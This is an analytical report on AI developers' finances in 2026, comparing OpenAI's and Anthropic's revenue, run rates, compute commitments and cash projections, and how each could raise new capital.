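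OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Citing the Journal's reporting, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Adding it back gives $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss that Dina cites from the Financial Times. Several newspapers therefore agree, but they may all have drawn on the same update to investors. Their agreement makes it likely that they copied OpenAI's numbers correctly, but it doesn't show whether an auditor would accept them.

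| Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted operating result | about +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Net loss | 23.3 | not public |
| Cash at 30 September | 131.9 | more than 100 |
| Kind of source | unaudited filing | press reports |

Comparing Anthropic's operating loss with OpenAI's adjusted loss would understate the gap between them by $2.6 billion.

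OpenAI's adjusted loss seems a fair guide to its cash burn, although 金融界 warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash burn. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, an average of $11.3 billion a quarter, which is slightly more than its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters. The difference could be spending on equipment or advance payments for compute.

OpenAI's cash is the least certain entry in the table, because dpa-AFX reported it as "liquid funds", a term with no fixed meaning. For Anthropic on the same date, it could have meant $96 billion, $132 billion or $147 billion. If OpenAI's figure included, say, $15 billion that it could borrow but hadn't yet, its cash would run out four and a half months sooner than the figure implies, at a burn of $40 billion a year.

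### Checking run rates against quarters

A run rate should be consistent with revenue for the quarter it falls in. Four times the quarter's revenue gives the average annualized rate for that quarter. If revenue is growing steadily, the run rate should be below that average early in the quarter and above it at the end.

Anthropic's revenue figures are consistent with each other. Its $16.96 billion quarter corresponds to an average annualized rate of $67.8 billion. That falls between the $65 billion its reported rate crossed in July and the rate of about $71 billion it later filed for 30 September.

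Anthropic's definition of its annualized revenue allows a closer check. The company multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to The National Law Review (2026). A rate for 31 July therefore mostly describes the middle of July, and one for 30 September the middle of September. If the rate rose steadily from $65 billion to $71 billion, it was about $68 billion in mid-August, the middle of the quarter. That implies quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. The July figure came from unnamed sources, who were right in this case.

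OpenAI's reported annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion at the end of September fails the same test. It implies revenue of $5.8 billion in September alone. The quarter's total was $10 billion, which leaves $4.2 billion for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. Revenue would have had to fall slightly from the second quarter's $2.2 billion a month and then almost triple in September.

In October, before OpenAI had reported the quarter, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below the earlier reports. At that rate, September brought in $4.2 billion. Monthly revenue of $2.6 billion, $3.3 billion and $4.2 billion would add up to about $10 billion, so the lower rate is possible, but only if revenue grew by more than a quarter each month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said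 that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter, which makes such fast growth more believable.

One of the two published explanations for the $20 billion gap in OpenAI's revenue run rate comes from an anonymous source, who told Reuters that it arose mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves them out. Cloud partners would have to provide 29% of the larger figure to account for the whole gap. That is plausible, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

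The other explanation is that investors made an arithmetic mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that they heard revenue had grown by 70% and applied this to a rate of $40 billion from August, which gives $68 billion. The right base might have been the rate at the end of June. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue implies an average rate of $27 billion, and growth at that quarter's pace would have raised it to about $29 billion by then. Adding 70% to that gives about $50 billion. This fits the numbers well, but the period that the 70% covered is a guess.

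Even the corrected rate of $50 billion a year may be too high. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, so it earned about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $22.4 billion over nine months. To reach the $35 billion it expects for the year, it needs $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as the $12.5 billion that a steady $50 billion rate would produce. The annual forecast therefore implies that growth stopped in September, after three months in which revenue had grown quickly. OpenAI may have given investors a cautious forecast, September may have been an unusually good month, or the run rate may include something that the accounts don't count as revenue. Until OpenAI publishes accounts, $40 billion (four times the third quarter) is a safer starting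 point than $50 billion.

Accounting for cloud sales also affects revenue comparisons. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the fee as a cost. At the 16% fee that Reuters calculated, deducting the fees would lower Anthropic's first-half revenue by about $1.3 billion. The true figure may be higher, because Hindustan Times reports a $2.7 billion rise in fees to partners of all kinds. Deducting the fees would not change the operating loss, because revenue and costs would fall by equal amounts. Losses and cash are therefore better than revenue for comparing the two companies' chances of running out of money.

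### What the parent companies' accounts show

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX publish their cash, operating cash flow, capital spending and debt, which is what a forecaster needs to judge whether the parent company can pay. They publish almost nothing about what their AI laboratories cost.

In past annual reports, Alphabet has given separate results for its services and its cloud business, and has grouped the cost of developing general AI models with other central expenses. It doesn't publish a separate profit or loss for Google DeepMind. Its capital spending doesn't show how much goes to Google DeepMind either, because the same data centres can train models, answer searches and serve cloud customers. Some of them serve Anthropic, in which Google has invested about $23 billion. A rise in Alphabet's AI spending could therefore mean more money for Google DeepMind or more capacity for one of its main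 competitors.

Meta has reported separately on its apps and on Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, but not on its AI laboratories. Its headcount figure also covers the whole company.

SpaceX's accounts show more, because it reports AI revenue and AI capital spending. But most of the AI revenue is rent for computing capacity, so it reveals little about how well xAI's own models are selling. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rental contract alone would be worth $3.75 billion a quarter, about 25% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue and perhaps half of its AI revenue. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so forecasters should also test SpaceX's finances without that income.

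Regulators sometimes get companies to disclose more detail. In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract, according to capefearadvisors. The SEC released the letter about six weeks later, in July. Such letters are worth checking when a parent company's accounts report an important AI contract only as part of a larger total.

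## Projecting revenue against compute costs

A developer's accounts show how much cash it had on a particular day. Whether it can still pay for safety work two or three years later depends on how much money it receives and spends in between. Most of the uncertainty comes from revenue, which customers can cut at short notice, and compute, which the developer has to order years ahead.

### The yearly cash equation

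For each year of the forecast:

closing cash = opening cash + revenue − cost of serving customers − research compute − staff and other costs + new capital

One year's closing cash is the next year's opening cash, so a mistake about 2027 carries through to every later year. The terms depend on different things:

- Revenue is the number of customers times how much each one uses times the price.
- The cost of serving customers is the compute that runs the models for them, including people who use them for free. It rises with usage and falls as the developer finds cheaper ways to run a model.
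- Research compute covers training runs, experiments and most safety research. Managers can choose how much to buy until they sign long contracts. After that they mostly choose what to use the chips for.
- Staff and other costs include salaries, marketing and the fees that cloud partners keep. Pay in shares counts only when it leads to a tax bill, because the equation is in cash.
- New capital is money from selling shares or borrowing. Setting it to zero shows whether a developer depends on investors.

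Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a convenient test of the equation. The company began the quarter with $131.7 billion in cash and took in $17.0 billion of revenue. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and about $4.6 billion on staff and other cash costs (revenue minus compute minus the adjusted profit of $2.5 billion). It seems to have raised no capital. The equation gives closing cash of $134.1 billion, and the actual figure was $131.9 billion.

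The $2.2 billion error may come from a reversal of the payment timing that lifted cash flow above profit in the first half. Over the nine months, the two differences cancel almost exactly. CNN Chile reports an adjusted profit of $4.08 billion, and the cash flow adds up to about $4.1 billion. A forecaster making yearly projections can probably ignore payment timing, but not the uncertainty about revenue, which is many times larger.

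### Three ways to project revenue

The simplest method is to extend past growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 132% to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by 144% to about $11.6 billion in the second and by 47% to about $17.0 billion in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on CNBC. The table extends these figures from October 2026 to September 2027 under five assumptions.

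| Assumption about each of the next four quarters | Revenue for the year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Revenue stays at its third-quarter level | 68 |
| Growth keeps shrinking by two-thirds a quarter, as it did from 144% to 47% | 82 |
| Revenue rises by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the third | 122 |
| Revenue grows 47% a quarter | 194 |
| Revenue grows 144% a quarter | about 990 |

All of these projections extend the same three quarters, and even without the last row the highest is almost three times the lowest. Extrapolation is reasonable for a quarter or two, but over a year or more the result depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

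A forecaster can instead estimate revenue from customers and prices. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September, including more than 1,900 who spent at least $1 million and about 250 who spent at least $10 million, according to Financial Express. If each had spent only the minimum for its group, their spending would have totaled about $5.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months was about $35 billion, so customer counts alone are a poor guide to revenue, and the forecast depends on how much the heavy users spend.

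Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900 on average. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly 70% of revenue came from customers that Anthropic already had a year before. This is good news about the product, but it also means that revenue could fall a long way if existing customers cut their spending, even if none of them left.

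Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the five largest contributed about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of the year, with none above 10%. Their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, according to The Indian Express (2026). The top five roughly doubled their spending over that period, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while everyone else's more than quadrupled. Losing an average member of the top five would now cost Anthropic about $0.7 billion a quarter, which is 4% of revenue but more than the third quarter's operating loss.

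Anthropic would also lose some revenue if it enforced its own rules more strictly. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms.

Prices matter because a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. A customer who needs nothing better than last year's model can buy an equally good one for less this year, perhaps from a competitor. If the price halves, usage has to double to keep revenue level. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore explain only about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed, and slower growth in usage must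 explain nearly all of the rest.

The last method is to cap revenue by the size of the market. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect puts its market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. Few customers would pay the full value of the work AI does for them. If AI did 10% of the work and customers paid 10% of that work's value, the whole industry would earn $400 billion a year. Changing both guesses to 5% gives $100 billion, and changing both to 20% gives $1.6 trillion.

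A cap this loose can only rule out extreme forecasts. In the 144% row of the table, Anthropic would be earning at a rate of $2.4 trillion a year by the summer of 2027, or 6% of the value of all knowledge work, so a forecaster can safely drop that row. The 47% row stays under the cap for 2027, but another year of the same growth would take Anthropic past $1 trillion a year and over the cap. The cap therefore matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, while the customer figures are most useful for the year or two in between.

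### Two readings of the third quarter

Which of those rows to use depends largely on why Anthropic's growth slowed. Understanding AI describes two possibilities. If revenue keeps growing exponentially, Anthropic will easily pay for the compute it has ordered. If demand for its products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to saturation, it could struggle to pay.

thezvi thinks the slowdown was temporary and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He points to data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model, users' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Anthropic's shortage of compute may also have limited its sales for at least part of the year.

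The case for saturation is that Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, which tend to fall as a company grows. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, even though it had more customers and had rented extra computers. If new models and more capacity did not increase the amount of revenue added, demand may be weakening.

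The run rate is the best early evidence, and it suggests the slowdown is temporary. It rose by only 4% to 5% a month between July and the end of September, then jumped by $10 billion (14%) to $81 billion, as NDTV Profit reported, apparently in October alone. Fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion if the run rate kept growing at October's pace, and about $20 billion if it stayed at $81 billion. Both figures are higher than the 15% growth in the table's second row would give, but neither reaches the $25 billion that another quarter of 47% growth would bring, and one good month is weak evidence.

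For 2027, about $122 billion (the middle row) seems a fair central estimate, though $68 billion and $194 billion are serious possibilities. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time.

### Whether a model repays its development

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs much more. If they are right, a developer short of money could stop its losses by slowing the development of new models, but if they are wrong, it loses money even on its finished models.

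Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and has commercial relationships with both companies. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything the company sold from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. They estimated revenue at $6 billion, based on OpenAI's reported monthly sales. They estimated costs at $4 billion for compute to serve customers, $1 billion for staff pay, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative expenses. Each figure involves some guesswork. For example, they assigned 40% of employees' share awards to running the models because about 40% of compute was used for that.

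The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range many times and records each result. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for serving compute, had a median of 30% and a 90% interval of 25% to 45%. After staff, marketing and administration costs, the median margin was −5%, with an interval of −30% to 10%. Neither margin subtracts research costs or the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly passed on to Microsoft.

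Sevilla and colleagues then compared the $2 billion of gross profit with the cost of developing GPT-5. They counted only the four months before its release, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40% of even this narrow estimate while it was OpenAI's main model. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed ten months to earn back the full $5 billion, or from about seven to about thirteen months across the interval for gross margin.

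The intervals don't account for uncertainty about which research to count. A model builds on earlier models and on failed experiments, and there's no clean way to divide their cost. Counting more of that work would make GPT-5 look less profitable, while crediting it for its contribution to later models would make it look more profitable. Sevilla and colleagues also raised their estimate of serving costs in March 2026, after people familiar with the matter gave them new information.

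Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was much higher than GPT-5's. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving paying customers cost the company $2.4 billion in that period, up 135% from a year earlier. That implies a cost of about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion, so the margin on paying customers rose from about 13% to 85% in a year. Including the most that free access could have cost lowers the 2026 margin to 81%, which is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's 30%.

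Free users explain part of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025, which would leave a margin of around 66% on those users alone. It spent about $4 billion more serving free users. Free users accounted for at most a fifth of Anthropic's serving costs.

Anthropic's models also pass the repayment test. They earned about $13.3 billion after serving costs in the first half of 2026. The company's total operating costs in the previous half-year, including research, were about $9.4 billion. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its compute between customers and research, so the figure for serving costs could be too low. But even if serving costs were twice that figure, the models would have earned $10.2 billion, still more than the previous half-year's costs.

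This result depends on growth. Anthropic's revenue was almost five times that of the previous half-year, and if it had stayed at $3.4 billion, the same models wouldn't have come close to paying for themselves. A high margin also doesn't protect a developer from falling prices. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same usage in the first half of 2026, its margin on paying customers would still have been 71%, but its profit from serving them would have dropped from $13.9 billion to $5.8 billion. Serving costs so little that nearly every dollar off the price comes out of the cash available for research, staff and safety work.

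OpenAI hasn't published a serving margin for 2026, so a forecaster has to start from an estimate such as Epoch AI's and allow for improvement. Anthropic's margin rose from 13% to 85%, so a year-old figure can be badly misleading.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, while customers can reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, but at the end of June Anthropic had $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, about 15% of what it owes for compute and other commitments over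 the next year.

The company warns investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

How large they are depends on who is counting:

- Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade in September, using an earlier confidential draft of the prospectus.
- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in October, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.
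- A press tally in the same week reached $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) credits it to MarketWatch, and The Indian Express to The New York Times. It includes the most that Anthropic might pay under contracts that depend on conditions, such as how much capacity the supplier delivers.
- Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, after leaving it blank in the first public filing. This covers purchases and leases up to 2045, including leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September.
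- An update on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports.

The tallies differ mainly because some count minimum payments and others count maximum payments, and because they cover different periods. Anthropic also kept signing contracts. Its deal with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion in May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026) and up to $120.5 billion by October.

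These totals exclude the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it may pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount. Including that amount brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

For a cash forecast, the dates matter more than the total. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months to September 2027 and a cumulative total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic would owe an average of about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. The rest averages $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. The risk is greatest in the three years from late 2027, when the yearly bill is much larger than Anthropic's current revenue.

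### What it could cancel, defer or resell

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is in contracts that can be terminated or that depend on unmet conditions. EconoTimes gives no breakdown, but two contracts could account for most of it.

The SpaceX deal is the larger one. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times. After initial periods that end in early 2027, either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Leaving would cost Anthropic about $9 billion during the notice period and then save it about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX could leave when computing capacity is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

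The other is a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda. Lambda missed a deadline to secure a lease on a site, so either side can now end the contract, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

The three big cloud contracts are much harder to escape. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that it pays only as the providers deliver. So if a data centre opens a year late, the bill for it comes a year late too, but the bill still comes on time if customers arrive a year late.

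Under a March 2026 deal with the chipmaker Broadcom, Anthropic can defer certain chip lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), so deferring $10 billion of rent for three years at 9% would leave Anthropic owing about $13 billion. The terms get worse if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, which is when it is most likely to need to defer rent. The rate then rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report. At 13%, the same deferral would leave Anthropic owing about $14.4 billion.

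Resale would probably help Anthropic least. In October it announced a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the owner can sell the chips, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom pays the difference. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion, and the financiers would lose whatever part of the remaining $11 billion they couldn't recover from Anthropic. The guarantee helps Anthropic get the chips, but it protects the lenders if Anthropic stops paying. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that these chips, which Broadcom makes to Google's design, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A slump in AI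 would make both kinds harder to lease.

That leaves about $680 billion, or 76% of the total, that Anthropic probably can't avoid paying. Reuters estimated from the earlier draft that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

### The same commitments, with demand on time and a year late

This simple projection starts from the $246 billion that Anthropic probably had after its November share sale and adds no further capital. The compute bill for serving and research is $71 billion in the year to September 2027 and $116 billion in each of the next two years. Staff and other cash costs take a quarter of revenue, slightly less than the 27% in the third quarter.

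If demand arrives on time, revenue is $120 billion in the first year, $180 billion in the second and $240 billion in the third. If it arrives a year late, revenue stays at its current rate of $68 billion for a year and then follows the same path.

| Year to 30 September ($ billion) | Compute bill | Revenue, on time | Closing cash | Revenue, a year late | Closing cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71 | 120 | 265 | 68 | 226 |
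| 2028 | 116 | 180 | 284 | 120 | 200 |
| 2029 | 116 | 240 | 348 | 180 | 219 |

The delay costs Anthropic $129 billion over three years, but its cash never falls below $200 billion. In the probability formula, both cases count as having enough cash without new capital. Without the share sale, Anthropic would have started with $132 billion and fallen to $86 billion, which is uncomfortable but still enough to keep operating.

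A permanent shortfall in demand is a bigger threat than a delay. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would burn $65 billion a year from October 2027 and have about $15 billion left at the end of 2030. If a tenth of the extra $150 billion to $175 billion fell due by then, it would have no cash left. Without the share sale, it would run out of cash in the year to September 2029.

The result also depends on how much more compute Anthropic orders. thezvi expects it to need more than it has already signed for. If its compute bills were twice as large and demand arrived on time, Anthropic would end the third year with $45 billion. If demand came a year late, it would have $13 billion left in September 2028 and run out within two months. The same delay would be harmless at today's level of commitments. A forecaster should update the commitments each time Anthropic reports them, and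 reassess the risk after any large new contract, even if revenue is growing well.

Cancelling the SpaceX contract would reduce the losses from a delay in demand. If the schedule includes the contract's full $37 billion a year, dropping it would cut the second year's bill from $116 billion to $79 billion and turn a $26 billion burn into an $11 billion surplus. But Anthropic would then have less capacity when the demand came.

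This crude projection spreads the bill evenly, but the bill probably rises each year, which would make the first years easier and 2030 harder. Anthropic might also have to rent extra compute at short notice if demand came on time, as it did in the third quarter, so the on-time figures are probably too high.

OpenAI has much less room for a delay. It expects to bring in $105 billion of revenue and burn $40 billion in 2027, which implies cash spending of about $145 billion. It would start the year with roughly $90 billion in cash if it burned about $11 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at this year's $35 billion and spending didn't change, OpenAI would burn $110 billion a year and run out of cash in about ten months. Some costs would fall along with revenue, though. If OpenAI saved 50 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, it would burn $75 billion a year and its cash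 would last about fourteen months. Either way, a one-year delay that Anthropic could absorb would leave OpenAI needing new capital by early 2028 at the latest.

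## Judging whether new capital will be available

Whether OpenAI can raise the new capital it will need depends on who has the money, what they ask for in return and how quickly they might lose interest. Market prices are a rough check on any guess, because lenders charge AI developers and their suppliers more when they expect trouble.

### Where the money comes from

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a chosen group of investors, such as venture capital firms, state-owned funds and wealthy individuals. It must find investors who accept its valuation (the value of the whole company implied by the share price) and believe that a listing or takeover will eventually let them sell. It doesn't need public accounts or a credit rating. OpenAI has raised $122 billion this year, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), so private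 investors can supply very large sums when they are keen.

Listing on a stock exchange lets a company sell shares to almost anyone, and it can sell more later. But it must then publish its accounts, and its market value changes daily. Demand for new listings can also disappear for months in a slump, just when a company is most likely to need the money.

Lenders share none of the gains if a company does well, so they care mainly about whether it will repay them. They rely on credit ratings, which are "investment grade" from AAA down to BBB− and "junk" from BB+ down. Many pension funds and insurers can't buy junk bonds. The American market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth $8.6 trillion and the junk market $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. A $50 billion bond sale would add about 0.6% to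 the first or 3% to the second.

That explains why bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings in September, as Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic will probably have to wait for one, because bond-fund managers expect the three main agencies to put it in the double-B range, which is below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax, told The Business Times in *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) that Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

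A developer with a weak credit rating can borrow on a supplier's stronger one. In a deal called Big Sky, a separate company raised $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, so the debt received an investment-grade rating.

Suppliers also invest directly. All seven companies in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale make chips or memory, or rent out computing capacity. They want the developer to keep buying, so they may invest when an ordinary investor would not. But a slump in AI would also hurt their own profits and share prices, making them least reliable as investors when the developer most needs capital.

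Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratories can rely on their parents' profits, as long as managers and shareholders stay willing to spend them.

### How much of an announced sum a developer can spend

An announced investment may come in instalments (tranches) that depend on conditions. For example, capefearadvisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that opens only as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity. Delays at Amazon's data centres would therefore delay the loan. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in May 2029.

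The face value of Anthropic's remaining sources of funding is about $97 billion, but each has limits.

| Source | Face value ($ billion) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | 15 | Anthropic has to repay it in cash |
| Convertible notes from Broadcom | 42 | only defers payments on chip leases |
| Convertible notes from Amazon and Google | 35 | at least some probably depends on delivery of compute |
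| Amazon's option to invest more | 5 | Amazon decides whether to use it |

The Business Times reports $77 billion in optional notes, and subtracting Broadcom's $42 billion leaves the $35 billion. If $8 billion of lease payments came due in a year, Anthropic could use at most $8 billion of Broadcom's notes that year, however short of cash it was. A cautious forecaster would count the $15 billion bank line in full and count the rest only when the conditions seem likely to hold.

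Investment from a supplier needs a different adjustment, because some of it goes back to the supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to buy $10 billion of chips. If the developer would have bought all of them anyway, the deal leaves it with $10 billion more for other things, such as salaries. If it would have bought only $4 billion worth, it has $4 billion more for other things, and the remaining $6 billion goes to extra chips. A forecaster who adds the investment to the yearly cash equation as new capital must therefore also add any extra purchases to the compute bill.

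Google has put about $23 billion into Anthropic, which owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity. The investment news site Parameter reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has pledged up to $40 billion, in which case Anthropic had yet to receive at least $17 billion. A forecast that counts the full pledge as cash but leaves the computing purchases out of Anthropic's costs would make the company look much safer than it is.

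### Two companies raising money in the same autumn

Anthropic sold its shares in a falling market. In early October, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their valuation to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November.

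Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It sold roughly 8% of the company, counting shares promised to employees, for $117.6 billion before fees.

The share price has swung widely since. It opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.90 five days later, below the offer price. By 3 December it was about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic keeps the money it raised whatever happens to the share price, but the price will affect how much it would raise in a second sale.

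OpenAI sought much less money and had more trouble raising it. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October, and at the end of the month it cut the target to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By early November it had secured $11 billion. *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that a group from the United Arab Emirates was to lead the round and that OpenAI hoped wealthy individuals would make up the difference.

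By the beginning of December, OpenAI had raised about $15 billion in a round that was still open. Exame reports that OpenAI has given investors more time and postponed its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. It also plans to borrow, which could be more expensive because no major credit agency has rated it. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that backers are worried about the valuation.

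The missing $5 billion would cover only about six weeks of OpenAI's expected burn in 2027, so the reason for investors' reluctance matters more than the size of the shortfall. If they only think the price is too high, OpenAI can lower it. Raising $40 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would give new investors about 3% of the company. At a quarter of that valuation they would get about 11%, which would hurt existing shareholders but still raise the money OpenAI needs. If investors doubt that OpenAI will ever make a profit, a lower price may not persuade them to invest.

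Revenue figures published since then support the gloomier explanation. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Investors told the Wall Street Journal that they had grown more worried about OpenAI's finances. The company replied that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, though that figure may include more than cash.

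By its own projections, OpenAI would still be roughly $100 billion to $130 billion short by the end of 2030, even with the $15 billion it has just raised. Anthropic raised about as much as OpenAI would need when it listed in November, so one very successful listing could cover the gap. But the projections assume that OpenAI's revenue will triple in 2027, and each quarter of flat sales makes the listing more necessary and harder to sell.

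### Turning a bond price into a probability

Lenders charge a risky company more interest than they charge the government. A forecaster can convert this extra yield into an approximate chance of default:

yearly chance of default ≈ extra yield / share of the loan lost in default

Suppose a company pays 3 percentage points more interest than the government does, and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money if it defaults. For each $100 they lend, they collect an extra $3 a year. If the chance of default is 5% a year, their expected loss is 5% of $60, or $3, so on average they do as well as they would lending to the government. The company then has a 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 chance of getting through three years without defaulting, and about a 14% chance of defaulting in that time.

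The formula ignores the interest that lenders lose along with the loan. If the government pays 5% and the company 8%, including that interest lowers the yearly chance of default to about 4.6%. The assumed loss matters more. If lenders expected to lose 80%, the same 3-point gap would imply a 3.75% chance of default a year.

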